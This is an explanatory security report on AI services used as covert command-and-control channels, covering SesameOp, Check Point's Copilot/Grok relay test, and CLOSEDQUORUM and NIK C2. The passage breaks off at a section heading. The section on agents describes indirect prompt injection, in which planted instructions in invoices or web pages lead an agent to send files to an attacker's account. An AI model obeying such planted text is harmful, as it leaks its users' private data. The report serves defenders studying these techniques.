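# AI services as covert channels for malware and hijacked agents

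## How attackers hide their traffic in trusted online services

Attackers use a command and control (C2) link to send orders to a compromised machine and receive results. Most malware is of little use to its operator without this link, so defenders look for it and attackers try to disguise it. One way to disguise it is to route it through online services that companies use every day, such as file storage, chat, spreadsheets and calendars. A trusted service is one whose traffic an organization normally allows. A covert channel is communication hidden inside traffic or content that looks legitimate.

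Many organizations now allow traffic to AI services, as they do for other trusted online services. Researchers have begun to report malware and hijacked AI systems that send their messages through AI services. This works mostly the same way as hiding traffic in other trusted services.

### One infected machine, two ways to reach it

Suppose an employee in an accounts department opens a malicious attachment. It installs an implant, which is malware that stays on the machine and acts for the attacker. Every few minutes, the implant checks the attacker's rented server for orders. The first order is to list the files on the machine, and the implant sends back the list. The second is to upload the payroll folder, and the implant sends that too. The orders and replies are command and control (C2) traffic, and the upload is exfiltration, the movement of stolen data out of the victim's systems.

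The implant makes the first contact because firewalls generally reject unsolicited connections from outside but apply much looser rules to egress, the traffic that leaves a network. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates that an attacker has a 90% chance of establishing C2 from inside a small or medium-sized firm, with a range of 80% to 100%. The estimate is plausible because such firms often have hardly any egress rules. Few limit outgoing traffic to approved destinations, and few would notice the extra connections.

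Even so, the rented server is a weak point. Its address may be new, no other machine in the company has a reason to contact it, and once one victim reports it, every other network can block it. Organizations such as Spamhaus track the addresses and domain names of C2 servers. *Threat Actors Leverage Internet Services to Enhance Data Theft* (2023), a study by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, reports that obscure protocols and unusual ports also expose an implant.

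An attacker can put orders for the implant in a document in an ordinary cloud storage account. The implant reads the document and writes its results back, so the storage service acts as a relay and the attacker and implant never connect directly. The company's firewall records only an encrypted connection to a large provider, which the same machine contacts all day for legitimate reasons. The only address to block is the provider's own, and blocking it would also cut off employees who need the service for their work.

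Some attackers get part of this benefit by renting a server inside a big cloud. *Plug. Play. Persist. Inside a Ready-to-Go Havoc C2 Infrastructure* (2025) describes an attacker who ran Havoc, a toolkit for controlling compromised machines, from an address that belongs to Microsoft. Many organizations cannot practically block a whole range of a major provider's addresses, but they can usually still block the one rented server once somebody has identified it. If the attacker relays traffic through a shared service instead, defenders have no separate server to block.

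Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Exposing the Undercurrent* (2026) describes an espionage campaign that used this kind of relay. By February 2026, a group that Google suspects of links to China had broken into 53 organizations in 42 countries, mainly telecommunications companies and government bodies. The group's malware, GRIDTIDE, took its orders from a Google Sheets spreadsheet and wrote its results there, without exploiting any flaw in Sheets. The investigation that exposed GRIDTIDE began with a program's odd behavior on one customer's server rather than with anything in the network traffic. Google did not directly observe the group stealing sensitive data, though the malware could transfer files in both directions.

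### How common the practice is

The best count of malware families that abuse legitimate internet services comes from Recorded Future and uses old data, from 2021 and 2022. Of the more than 400 families it examined, 25% abused such services somewhere in their infrastructure, and 68.5% of those used more than one service. Infostealers, which steal passwords and other data, abused legitimate services most often, at 37%. The shares for mobile malware, backdoors and loaders (programs that install other malware) were between 14% and 17%. Recorded Future's explanation is that infostealers need little more than a place to deposit stolen data, and that many of their buyers lack the skill to run a server.

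"Abuse" covers four different practices in that study:

- full C2, the two-way relay described above;
- dead drop resolving, in which malware reads the address of its real C2 server from a public page, such as a social media profile, and then connects to that server directly;
- payload delivery, in which the service hosts further malware for download;
- exfiltration, a deposit of stolen data.

Exfiltration was the most common use, found in 47% of the families that abused services, while 29% used them for full two-way C2. Only about 7% of all the families in the study therefore ran two-way C2 through a trusted service. Among the families that abused services, 38% of backdoors, which need ongoing communication with their operator, used them for full C2, compared with 9% of infostealers. Cloud storage was the most commonly abused type of service, with 43 families, followed by messaging applications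 with 30.

The sample consisted of malware that Recorded Future had already detected, and it excluded ransomware and programs that mine cryptocurrency. The researchers expected the practice to grow but acknowledged that they could not demonstrate a trend. Their only earlier point of comparison, a 9% figure published by the security firm Anomali in 2016, is based on individual malware samples instead of families.

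Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, publishes a yearly table of the techniques that attackers use. For 2025, *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the use of web services for C2 at 15.5%, second in its C2 list behind the transfer of further tools onto a victim's machines (24.5%). It puts exfiltration over web services at 5.8%, including 2.9% for exfiltration to cloud storage. These newer figures come from work on break-ins, not from a collection of malware, so 15.5% does not represent a fall from 25%.

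*Identity Abuse Through Trusted Communication Channels* (Batchelor, 2026) reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks logged 1,490 alerts about collaboration tools in July 2025 and 6,799 in June 2026. We can learn very little about C2 from these alerts, because 99% of them concerned phishing by chat or voice, in which the attacker deceives a person. The article also describes one relevant intrusion, from December 2025, in which an attacker altered the firewall appliances of a manufacturing company in Poland so that they sent a stolen password to a Slack channel the attacker controlled. The attacker needed no other tool, because the appliances had a built-in feature for sending notifications to Slack.

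The remaining evidence for 2025 and 2026 consists of individual cases. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) describes Russian and Iranian state groups that kept running C2 through legitimate services. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) also describes thieves who uploaded stolen developer credentials to new GitHub repositories, and others who moved payment-card data out of online shops through the payments company Stripe. Groups affiliated with China sent encrypted commands to infected machines in the descriptions of Google Calendar events, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare tracked 230 billion daily threats and here is what it found*. Cloudflare (2026), a large network and security provider, considers the technique standard by now and within reach of unskilled attackers.

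All these companies sell defenses, and their figures can't be combined with the 2023 study to calculate a growth rate. *Double-Edged Sword* (Tarahomi, 2026) complicates the picture of a general move into the cloud. It compared blocklisted web domains in 2021 and 2025 and found that the share running entirely on cloud services had dropped sharply, while attackers increasingly used the cloud for web hosting alone. The study covers where malicious domains are hosted, but not C2. It is safe to conclude only that abuse of trusted services is routine among both spies and thieves, and that nobody has published a good measure of how fast it is growing.

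### What the attacker gains, and what can go wrong

Attackers mainly exploit the provider's reputation. Blocklists are useless against a service that thousands of legitimate customers share, because blocking it would do more harm than the malware.

The provider also supplies the encryption. Connections to large services use TLS, the standard protocol for encrypting web traffic, so a network monitor can record where the traffic goes and how much there is, but not what it contains. A company can install equipment to decrypt and inspect its staff's traffic. Recorded Future recommends this but warns that it raises privacy and compliance problems.

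Using a trusted service also saves the attacker work. There is no server to rent, configure or keep running, and opening an account usually involves little vetting. After the operation, the attacker can delete the page or document in moments. Investigators often link attacks through domain registrations and certificates, but a relay inside someone else's service leaves no such records.

The relay's weakness is that it depends on an account the provider can close. Google cut off GRIDTIDE by closing the group's accounts and cloud projects, but providers do not always act. When researchers told Valve, the company behind the gaming platform Steam, that malware was reading C2 addresses from user profiles, Valve decided that its users' freedom to share information mattered more. Attackers also prepare for closure by spreading across services. A Russian espionage group that Recorded Future calls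 BlueBravo had already used Trello, Firebase and Dropbox when it moved from the note-taking service Notion to Microsoft OneDrive. Attackers must also work within the service's limits, and a company with no business use for a service can block it.

### What an AI service adds

Recorded Future observes that any service can in theory act as a relay if it has a public API that lets programs read and write data. An API is an interface for programs instead of people, and an API key is the secret string that identifies the account making a request. AI companies sell much of their product through APIs. Customers upload files, save conversations and store settings, and a program with the right key can retrieve them later. An AI service can therefore act as a relay even if its model generates no text.

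AI services can do more with a message than file storage or chat services, which deliver what somebody put into them. A model writes new text in response to each request, so a program can receive a useful reply with no person at the other end. Many AI assistants also fetch web pages on request, usually from the provider's servers, in which case the page's address never appears in the logs of the user's own network. Some services also run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that may have its own route to the internet. Customers pay for these features, and a defender who switched them off would remove much of the reason for having the service.

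Nobody has counted how many malware families use AI services in this way, so the case for concern rests on particular incidents and experiments. In March 2026 Recorded Future described the use of AI to support evasion as "not yet widely observed at the infrastructure layer", but expected more of it. Digitalisation World's *Red Report 2026*, a trade-press summary of a security vendor's research, names OpenAI and Amazon's cloud as services through which attackers route C2 traffic, but gives no number.

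### Agents and the instructions they read

In every example so far, the victim's machine or appliance ran something the attacker had installed or altered. With agents, attackers can sometimes skip that step. An agent is an AI model that uses tools for tasks such as reading mail, running code or fetching web pages. Someone in accounts might ask one to check the week's invoices against the orders, and it would search the mailbox, open the attachments and write a summary, choosing its steps as it went. To do this, it needs access to private data and often to the internet.

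The model only produces output such as text. To use a tool, it issues a tool call, a request that names the tool and gives the details of the task. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and returns the result, which the model processes before producing its next output. A tool call that fetches a web page or sends a file creates egress traffic like any other program's. The organization can set the surrounding software to record the request, refuse it or require a person's approval first.

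In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent will read, intending the agent to follow them. This can work because the model receives both the user's request and the text of an email or web page as input, and models do not always distinguish instructions from other content. Anyone who can send an invoice to an accounts department can include instructions for the agent that reads it. If the agent follows instructions to collect other files and send them elsewhere, it uses the access its user gave it. Newer models refuse many of these instructions, but not all. When an attack succeeds, the agent does what an implant would otherwise do, so there is no malicious program for antivirus software to find.

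### Four roles for an AI service

AI services play four roles in the published cases. The categories are this report's own, and a case can fit more than one.

An AI service can be a *message store*, holding orders and results for both sides to collect. Attackers have long used cloud storage the same way, and the method doesn't need the model's intelligence. SesameOp, malware found in a real intrusion, used OpenAI's Assistants API as a message store to pass its orders.

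A *web-fetch relay* depends on an assistant's ability to open web pages. The implant contacts only the assistant, which opens a page on a site the attacker controls and returns the contents. The attacker still has to run a site, but the victim's network never connects to it directly.

Malware uses an AI service as a *source of decisions* when it sends a model a description of its situation and acts on the answer. According to Mandiant, attackers have deployed PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, malware that queries language models while it runs. PromptSpy, an Android program that Recorded Future describes as a likely proof of concept, gets step-by-step directions from Google's Gemini for keeping itself active on a phone. Whether this counts as C2 is debatable, since the answers come from a model and no operator needs to be involved at that moment. The network traffic looks much like C2 through an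 AI service, because in both cases an unwanted program exchanges encrypted messages with a reputable AI company.

The last role, *permitted destination for an agent's data*, needs no implant. A careful organization may let its agent contact only the destinations on an allowlist, which will often include the AI provider's own address because the agent cannot work without it. An attacker who hijacks the agent through indirect prompt injection can then have it send files to the attacker's own account at that address. Even a correctly configured allowlist permits this, because it specifies which company can receive the files but not which account.

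## SesameOp, malware that passed its orders through OpenAI's Assistants API

In July 2025, Microsoft's incident-response team began investigating an intrusion in which the attackers had already been inside the victim's network for several months. The team found an implant that took its orders from an OpenAI account. Microsoft named it SesameOp and published its analysis on November 3, 2025. The case shows the message-store role at its simplest, because the attackers used OpenAI's servers only to hold text and never queried a model.

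### How the responders found it

The responders first found a set of web shells on the victim's machines. Web shells are scripts on a web server that run whatever commands they receive. Other malicious programs, placed around the network, passed commands to these web shells. The attackers had hidden those programs inside utilities from Visual Studio, Microsoft's suite of programming tools, by making the utilities load an extra file of the attackers' code. The programs would therefore have appeared in a list of running programs as familiar Microsoft tools.

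Because of this disguise, the responders looked for other Visual Studio utilities that loaded unusual files. They found several more files, including SesameOp, that could have connected the web shells to systems outside the network. Microsoft judged that the attackers wanted long-term access for espionage and that SesameOp's stealthy design suited that aim.

The machine running SesameOp may therefore have been the only one that needed to contact OpenAI, with the other compromised machines taking their orders from inside the network. Microsoft does not say how many machines ran SesameOp, or whether any of the other files it found gave the attackers another connection to the outside.

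### How the account carried orders and results

OpenAI offered the Assistants API to developers who wanted to build their own assistants, such as one that answers customers' questions about deliveries. The API stored each assistant's settings, reference documents and conversation messages on OpenAI's servers, so the developer's program did not have to. A program with the right API key could read and write this data.

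The attackers built such a key into the implant. On first contact, SesameOp registered the infected machine in the account, so one account could serve several machines. The operator then left an encrypted order there. The next time the implant checked the account, it copied the order to the victim's machine, deleted the original, and decrypted and ran the copy. It encrypted the result and saved it to the same account for the operator to collect. An order could also make the implant wait before checking again.

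TLS encryption kept the victim's network monitors from reading the messages, and the attackers' own encryption kept OpenAI from reading them, even though they were stored on its servers.

SecurityWeek's *SesameOp Malware Abuses OpenAI API* describes the API as a link between the implant and the group's own C2 server. Microsoft describes no such server. The attackers may have had one, perhaps to automate their side of the exchange, but they did not need one, because an operator with the key could write to the account from any computer.

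### No model took part

Microsoft found that the implant used neither OpenAI's software for building agents nor any function that runs a model, although the name of its main file suggests an OpenAI agent. OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* explains that developers stored messages in a "thread" and then started a "run" to have a model process them. Because these steps were separate, SesameOp was able to use the storage without starting a run.

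The implant's code shows only what the implant did. The operator had the same key and could also have queried a model by hand, for instance to get help with the intrusion. The account's records cover manual queries too. Microsoft and OpenAI investigated the account together and concluded that it had made limited API calls and had not interacted with any model. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Assistants API Exploited in 'SesameOp' Backdoor* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had found no evidence that anyone used its models in the case.

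Much of AI companies' work to prevent misuse concerns what their models will do. They train models to refuse harmful requests, and they run classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, on prompts and answers to catch what the training misses. SesameOp never prompted a model or received an answer from one, so a more cautious model would have made no difference, and a classifier run on the stored messages would have found only encrypted text. OpenAI could still have looked at how the account behaved. It is unusual for a customer to keep writing messages to an AI service without ever asking for a reply, though a developer testing a program might do so for a while.

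### Why there was nothing to patch

Microsoft shared its findings with OpenAI, which disabled an API key and the account that it believed the attackers had used. This should have cut off the copy of SesameOp that Microsoft analyzed, because that copy contained the key. To switch it to another account, the attackers would have needed another way into the machine to replace the key. Neither company has said when OpenAI disabled the account or whether copies at other organizations also depended on it.

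Microsoft said that SesameOp misused built-in capabilities and involved no vulnerability or misconfiguration. A vendor can usually fix a vulnerability with an update, and customers can check that they have installed it. But SesameOp used the API as documented, writing messages and reading them back with a valid key, so a change that prevented this would have broken the product for everyone else.

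Google Threat Intelligence Group took the same position on GRIDTIDE, the espionage malware that used Google Sheets as a relay, and noted that such attackers depend on cloud products working correctly. All these companies have a commercial interest in that conclusion, since Google owns Sheets and Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud. The published details still support it, because neither implant had to bypass any check that the service was supposed to make.

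An OpenAI spokesperson told Infosecurity Magazine that any web service could be abused in this way. That is slightly too broad, since the service must let programs write and read data, but SesameOp's method did not depend on OpenAI being an AI company.

### The end of the Assistants API

OpenAI shut down the Assistants API on August 26, 2026, as planned, and its migration guide confirms that the API is no longer available. SesameOp was not the reason for the shutdown. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced that it intended to retire the API when it released the replacement, the Responses API, in March 2025. Microsoft's team found the implant four months later, and OpenAI formally notified developers of the retirement in August 2025.

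Microsoft offered its own version of the Assistants API through its Azure cloud. Collab365's *Azure OpenAI retires Assistants API next week* (2026) reported that this version was due to retire on the same day and that Microsoft's Foundry Agents service would replace it.

The version of SesameOp that Microsoft described can therefore no longer work, because its requests to OpenAI now fail. The day after Microsoft's report, the security company Field Effect published *SesameOp malware uses OpenAI API for covert command and control* (2025), which noted that the shutdown might close this route. The company also expected the tactic to spread if attackers turned to other trusted cloud services.

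OpenAI's newer interfaces still store what customers write. The Conversations API, which replaced threads, can hold more than its predecessor: a thread contained only messages, while a conversation can also contain tool calls, their results and other data. OpenAI's documentation on data retention gives these periods:

| What the customer stores | How long OpenAI keeps it |
|---|---|
| Conversations and the items in them | Until the customer deletes them |
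| Uploaded files | Until the customer deletes them, or until an expiry date the customer sets |
| Vector stores (documents prepared for searching) | Until the customer deletes them |
| Responses | At least 30 days by default |

Replacing assistants with prompts did reduce what a program can store on its own. Under the old API, software could create assistants, which were bundles of settings and instructions, without a person's involvement. Only a person using OpenAI's web dashboard could create prompts, and OpenAI scheduled those to shut down as well, on November 30, 2026.

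This has little effect on the general risk, because a program with a valid key can still store text on OpenAI's servers and retrieve it later.

### The resemblance to older cloud-storage abuse

The closest older parallel is a set of programs that the espionage group OilRig, commonly believed to be based in Iran, used against Israeli organizations in 2022. The security company ESET found them in the networks of a manufacturer, a local government body and a healthcare organization, among others. OilRig used them mainly to keep its access to networks it had already broken into.

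Some of these programs logged in to a mailbox that the attackers controlled. The operators left orders there as draft emails, and the malware read the drafts, deleted them and saved its results as new drafts, so neither side ever sent an email. Other programs did the same with files in a OneDrive account, where each victim had a separate folder. SesameOp followed almost the same steps as the mailbox programs, but used an OpenAI account.

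| | OilRig's programs | SesameOp | GRIDTIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2022 | Found in July 2025 | Disrupted in February 2026 |
| Message store | Draft emails or OneDrive files | OpenAI's Assistants API | A Google Sheets spreadsheet |
| Known victims | Several organizations in Israel | One intrusion, victim not named | 53 organizations in 42 countries |
| Suspected origin | Iran | None published | China |
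| Other route to the attackers | One program could renew its access through a website, probably a hacked one | None described | An encrypted connection to a server the attackers controlled |

Microsoft called SesameOp's use of the API novel. The attackers' choice of service was new, but their method was several years old. The choice of service somewhat affects how well the traffic blends in.

ESET suggested that OilRig chose Microsoft's services because so many organizations use Office 365 that a few more connections attract no attention. In 2025 far fewer organizations had programs that called OpenAI's API, and in a company with none, SesameOp's connections would have been easier to notice than connections to OneDrive. They would have been harder to notice in a company that developed software with AI, because the attackers had hidden their code in programmers' tools, which by 2025 often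 contacted AI services for legitimate reasons.

A second difference, which favors the attacker, is that OpenAI's API is made for programs, so almost all of its legitimate traffic comes from outside a browser. To find GRIDTIDE, Google Threat Intelligence Group advised defenders to search for programs other than browsers that contact Google Sheets. That works because most people open their spreadsheets in a browser, but the same search doesn't help with OpenAI's API. Defenders have to know which programs have a reason to use the API, so the search that Microsoft published for its customers lists the connections by program.

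### What remains unknown

Microsoft has not named the victim, its country or its industry, and it has not attributed the intrusion to any group. Incident responders often keep such details confidential to protect the client. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether SesameOp came from a group that had used other cloud services before, as OilRig had, or from a newcomer.

It is also unclear how much the attackers used the channel. Microsoft's description of the exchange comes mainly from the implant's code, and the stored messages it shows are examples of what such messages might look like. The only published evidence of use is the statement that the account had made "limited API calls". That could mean the attackers had barely tried the channel or had used it sparingly over a long period. Neither company has said how many orders passed through the account or whether stolen files did.

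OpenAI itself may not have a complete record. According to its data-retention documentation, it normally keeps abuse-detection logs for up to 30 days, though it can keep them longer to protect its services or other people. OpenAI removed Assistants API data 30 days after the customer deleted it, and SesameOp deleted each order after collecting it. If the same periods applied in 2025, much of the evidence from the first months of the intrusion could have been gone by the time Microsoft's team arrived.

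Microsoft reported how long the attackers had been in the network, but not when they installed SesameOp. They could have used other tools for most of that time and added SesameOp near the end. The published facts therefore do not establish Field Effect's claim that using the API let the attackers evade traditional detection and stay in the network for months.

Whether the victim could have noticed sooner depends on what it was monitoring. Its own machines held at least two kinds of evidence, the web shells and the Visual Studio utilities that loaded unfamiliar code. The utilities eventually led the responders to SesameOp, and the alert that Microsoft lists for customers of its security software concerns this way of loading code, not traffic to OpenAI. Network traffic was a weaker clue. SesameOp connected through the machine's usual web proxy unless the attackers specified another route, so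 an organization that logged its proxy traffic might have had a record of every visit to OpenAI. But someone would still have had to ask why that machine was contacting an AI company, and few security teams had reason to do so before November 2025.

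## Check Point's test of Copilot and Grok as relays

SesameOp depended on an OpenAI account, so OpenAI could cut it off by disabling that account. In February 2026, researchers at the security company Check Point published *AI in the Middle*, which describes a relay that needs no account. In a controlled demonstration, a program on a test machine exchanged messages with the researchers' own website through two AI assistants, Microsoft's Copilot and xAI's Grok.

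### The two conditions and the result

The researchers asked whether an assistant's ability to fetch and summarize web pages could carry messages in both directions between malware and its operator.

They set two conditions for a service:

- anyone could use it without an account or an API key;
- the assistant would open any site the researchers chose, pass information to it and include the site's content in its answer.

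Grok and Copilot met both conditions. The researchers do not list services that failed, so their work doesn't show how common this combination was in early 2026. For the other end of the link, they registered a web address and built a small site about Siamese cats with help from an AI tool.

In each exchange, the program on the test machine opened the assistant's public web page, as a person would, and asked the assistant to read a page on the researchers' cat site. The request included some information about the machine. When the assistant fetched the page, it passed this information to the site, and the site's reply contained an order. The assistant repeated the order in its answer, where the program read it and carried it out. The test machine never contacted the cat site directly.

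The researchers first did this by hand, in a browser with nobody logged in, and then wrote the program to do it automatically. The program sent basic facts about the machine, received an order to open the Windows calculator, and opened it. Security researchers often use the calculator because opening it is harmless and shows that an outsider's command ran. The method worked with both assistants.

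A model handled every message in this test, whereas SesameOp never involved one. The providers therefore had a chance to refuse the messages. Some services try to block requests that obviously carry malicious or sensitive data, but these checks did not stop the test.

The test showed only that the relay was possible. Check Point Research does not report a success rate, a speed, a limit on the amount of data, or a trial against a company's security software. The method looks better suited to C2 than to large-scale exfiltration, because an order to an implant can be a few words long, while moving a payroll folder would probably take a great many requests.

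### What was new about it

Researchers had used a chatbot as a relay before Check Point's test. In 2023, Beckerich and colleagues built RatGPT, a demonstration in which ChatGPT passed messages between an attacker and a victim's machine. According to the survey *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (2025), RatGPT relied on plugins to give ChatGPT web access, and ChatGPT also generated code that the malware ran. *Living Off the LLM* (2025) describes RatGPT as a C2 pipeline that used public models and their APIs as a proxy. *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (October 2026) still cites it as a proof of concept for using a GPT model as a C2 channel.

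Plugins were optional additions to ChatGPT, and an API normally requires a key. By 2026, Check Point could get a similar result from the ordinary web pages of Copilot and Grok, without any credentials.

The Hacker News (2026) noted that in one sense the technique is no different from earlier campaigns that ran C2 through trusted sites. It also stressed that the attacker must first break into the machine by some other means and install malware. The relay therefore doesn't help an attacker get into a network, and once it is running, the victim's network monitors record roughly what they would have with GRIDTIDE. The test needed no account, which is the strongest reason to treat it as more than another example of an old practice.

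### Why the missing account matters

Check Point Research lists Gmail, Dropbox and Notion among the services that attackers have used for C2. Each depends on an account that the provider can close. If an assistant accepts anonymous visitors, the provider has no key to revoke and may have no account to block.

Accounts also provide evidence, as the SesameOp investigation showed. A provider would have to connect anonymous visits some other way, perhaps by looking for visitors who all asked for the same obscure page.

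The Hacker News wrote that anonymous access makes key revocation and account suspension "useless". That is fair, but a provider has at least three other measures.

The first is to block the destination site. Because every fetch goes through the assistant, one rule at the provider would cut off every infected machine that relied on that site, whichever company the machine belonged to. The attacker could set up another site, but implants that knew only the old address could not learn the new one through the blocked site. The site is hard to identify because its address does not appear in the victim's network logs. But the malware has to tell the assistant where to go, so an analyst who obtains a copy has a good chance of finding the address. The attacker also has to register and run the site, which leaves the kind of records that investigators use to link attacks. In this respect, the web-fetch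 relay exposes the attacker more than SesameOp did, because SesameOp's operators did not need a site.

A provider can also limit what the assistant will fetch, either by refusing to open pages for anonymous visitors or by opening only pages that a search engine already lists. This would inconvenience people who use a free assistant to summarize something new or obscure, but stricter rules for anonymous users are not unusual. Willison, in *Start using ChatGPT instantly*, noted that when OpenAI opened ChatGPT to people without accounts in April 2024, it blocked a wider range of prompts and answers for them. Those rules covered the subject of a conversation, but a provider could also set stricter rules for fetching pages. Limits on the number of requests and checks for automated visitors would help less on their own. The researchers expected such checks when they designed their program, and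 it still worked.

The third measure is to require users to sign in. The provider can then close an abuser's account, and an implant has to carry login details or find some on the victim's machine. Attackers can still open free accounts, as they do on Dropbox and Notion, but they lose the advantage that the test demonstrated and face the ordinary risks of using a trusted service as a relay.

| | SesameOp | The web-fetch relay |
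|---|---|---|
| Status | Malware from a real intrusion | Researchers' demonstration |
| What the attacker needs | An OpenAI account and its API key | A website, but no account |
| Does a model handle the messages? | No | Yes |
| What the provider can cut off | The key and the account | The destination site, or web fetching for anonymous visitors |

Check Point Research asks AI companies to require authentication, strengthen the controls on web fetching and give business customers more say over which outside addresses a model opens. Its argument about anonymous access is therefore best read as a criticism of how two products worked in early 2026. The companies that ran them could change how they worked, and one has since done so.

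### How Microsoft and xAI responded

The researchers reported their findings to the security teams at both companies. According to Check Point's blog, Microsoft confirmed the findings and changed how Copilot fetches web pages. Intelligibberish's *Researchers Turn Copilot and Grok Into Secret Malware Command Channels* (2026), an article on a small news site, adds that Microsoft did not specify the change. Check Point does not describe a second test, so outsiders cannot judge how effective the change was.

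A Microsoft spokesperson also played down the role of AI, saying that attackers on a compromised system will always try to use whatever services are available, including AI services, according to Techzine's *AI platforms open new route for malware campaigns*. Microsoft advised using several layers of defense, some to prevent infection and others to limit the damage afterwards. OpenAI had made nearly the same point about SesameOp. The advice is sound, but customers could not have fixed Copilot's web fetching themselves, and Microsoft did change it.

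A larger change came in August 2026, when Microsoft began requiring a login. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Forcing Copilot Users To Login But Not For Copilot Search Answers* (2026) quotes Krishna Madhavan, a product manager at Microsoft AI: "Going forward we are requiring all Copilot users to login." Nothing in the announcement connects the requirement to Check Point's work. It came while Microsoft was moving Copilot users to a redesigned app, starting on August 18. Basic chat remains free, and people can sign in with a personal Microsoft, Google or Apple account.

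The sign-in requirement has one exception. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, still shows AI-written answers called Copilot Search to people who have not signed in. The researchers did not test that feature. It responds to searches, and it would serve as a relay only if it also opened a page the user chose and passed information to that page.

Check Point mentions no reply from xAI. On February 20, three days after the research appeared, Intelligibberish wrote that xAI had not commented publicly on any change to Grok.

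The relay no longer works on Copilot in the form that the researchers tested, because anonymous visitors can no longer use the assistant. Someone with a free account might still be able to use the relay, depending on what Microsoft changed in February. It is unclear whether Grok still allows anonymous use. Godwin (2026), in *SpaceXAI's Grok*, reported in October that Grok still had a limited free tier, but a free service can require an account. The *Terms of Service* (2026) from Grok's owner, now called SpaceXAI, don't settle the question either, because they apply to anyone who uses the service.

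### Whether attackers have used it

When the research came out, Check Point said it had not seen attackers using the technique in active campaigns. A limited search of news coverage up to early December 2026 found no reports of real malware that used an assistant's web fetching as a relay.

That is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because on the network such malware would look like an employee using a chatbot. But it would still leave traces on the infected machine, as GRIDTIDE and SesameOp did, so if attackers had used the web-fetch relay widely, somebody would probably have found a copy by now. Attackers also have little need for the relay while ordinary cloud storage works well enough and doesn't require them to run a website.

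Researchers have since demonstrated at least one other C2 channel through an AI service. *Living off the AI*, by Darktrace, a security company that sells network monitoring, shows how an attacker could abuse the memory stores where Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, keeps information for later use. This method is closer to SesameOp's use of stored messages than to web fetching.

### Check Point's forecast for AI-driven malware

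Much of Check Point Research's report concerns what the researchers call AI-driven malware, which uses a model to make decisions. The connection that carries an operator's orders could also carry a description of the infected machine to the model and bring back advice.

Check Point's researchers wrote that the practical impact of AI-driven malware "remains limited", and that most examples were experimental, inconsistent or easy to reproduce with ordinary programmed rules. For example, a program that only has to choose between waiting and continuing can do so with a few lines of code, without contacting an AI service.

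Check Point's researchers expected attackers to gain most from using AI to analyze data and choose targets. Someone who breaks into hundreds of machines has to work out which ones matter and which files are worth taking, and a model could do much of that sorting. It could also make ransomware harder to notice. Many defenses raise an alarm when a program encrypts many files quickly, so an attacker who encrypted only a few valuable ones might not trigger it. This was a forecast that the researchers did not test. Check Point sells a product that inspects traffic to AI services, so it has a commercial interest in the warning, though that interest makes its modest view of existing malware more credible.

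Later reports describe more malware of this type. Arghire (2026), in *New x47.c Windows Botnet Weaponizes xAI Grok, AI API Draining*, describes a botnet, a group of infected machines under common control, that uses Grok to choose among predefined actions that help the malware stay on a machine. Grok does not pass on an operator's messages in this case. Because the actions are fixed in advance, the case also fits the researchers' description of AI doing work that ordinary rules could do. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) covers CLOSEDQUORUM, which consults several companies' models before it acts. Neely (2026), in *When command and control moves into model APIs*, points out that the researchers who analyzed CLOSEDQUORUM have not confirmed that anyone has used it in an attack.

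## CLOSEDQUORUM and NIK C2, malware that queries commercial models

Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, published an analysis of the CLOSEDQUORUM malware on September 22, 2026. Five weeks later it described NIK C2, a set of tools for controlling infected Windows machines. Both can query commercial AI models while they run. CLOSEDQUORUM asks several models what to do next, so nobody has to give it orders. NIK C2 takes orders from a person, who can also use the infected machine to send prompts to OpenAI.

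### How CLOSEDQUORUM chooses its next action

Fetterman (2026), in *The Closed Quorum*, describes a Windows implant for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Once on a machine, it consults up to four models one after another: DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google's Gemini. Each model picks an action from a fixed menu, and the implant carries out the action with the most votes. Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) lists four options:

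- *steal* starts three functions that collect passwords and other data;
- *inject* hides malicious code inside another program;
- *persist* makes sure that the implant stays on the machine;
- *move* does nothing in the copy that Talos analyzed, because that copy has no code for it.

An action can win with two of the four votes if the other two models disagree with each other. In a tie, the implant follows DeepSeek. Markovic (2026), in *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move*, adds that Qwen, Mistral and Gemini come next, in that order. If no model answers, the implant waits and tries again.

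According to Talos, as quoted by Decipher, the implant uses four providers so that it can still reach a decision when one or two of them do not respond or when a model refuses.

Talos considers the design important because it removes the operator from a whole phase of the attack. Most attackers who use AI still direct the work themselves, so their attention and working hours limit how much they can do. An implant that selects its own actions can keep operating when the attacker is not working.

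CLOSEDQUORUM seems to gain little from querying models. Recorded Future noted that infostealers already need little direction. CLOSEDQUORUM has three working actions, and a programmer could have made it run all three in a fixed order. Querying the models would help only if the best action depended on what the implant found on each machine, and Talos has not shown that the models' choices would beat a fixed order.

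### How NIK C2 uses OpenAI's models

NIK C2 works much more like traditional malware. Raghuprasad (2026) reports in *NIK C2* that its implant connects to servers the attackers run and has backup addresses in case defenders take a server down. Mascellino (2026) reports in *NIK C2 Malware Can Use Victims’ OpenAI Keys for AI Queries* that the malware supports more than 52 commands. An operator can use them to steal passwords, record keystrokes, capture the screen, or lock it and display a ransom demand without encrypting any files.

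One of the commands queries a model, which the operator chooses in the NIK C2 control panel after writing a prompt there. The attackers' server passes the prompt to the implant, which sends it to OpenAI from the victim's machine. The answer returns to the operator through the same server. An operator could use this to have a model pick out the valuable parts of the data the implant has collected.

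Raghuprasad argues that this removes a delay that used to help defenders. Attackers have usually stolen data first and sorted it later, which gave the victim some time to react. With NIK C2, they can steal and analyze data in one session.

The time saved is probably modest, because the operator can already download the data and paste it into any AI service a few minutes later. Sending the prompt from the victim's machine also helps the attacker because OpenAI sees a request from the victim's network, and the victim may pay for it.

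### How much evidence there is for each

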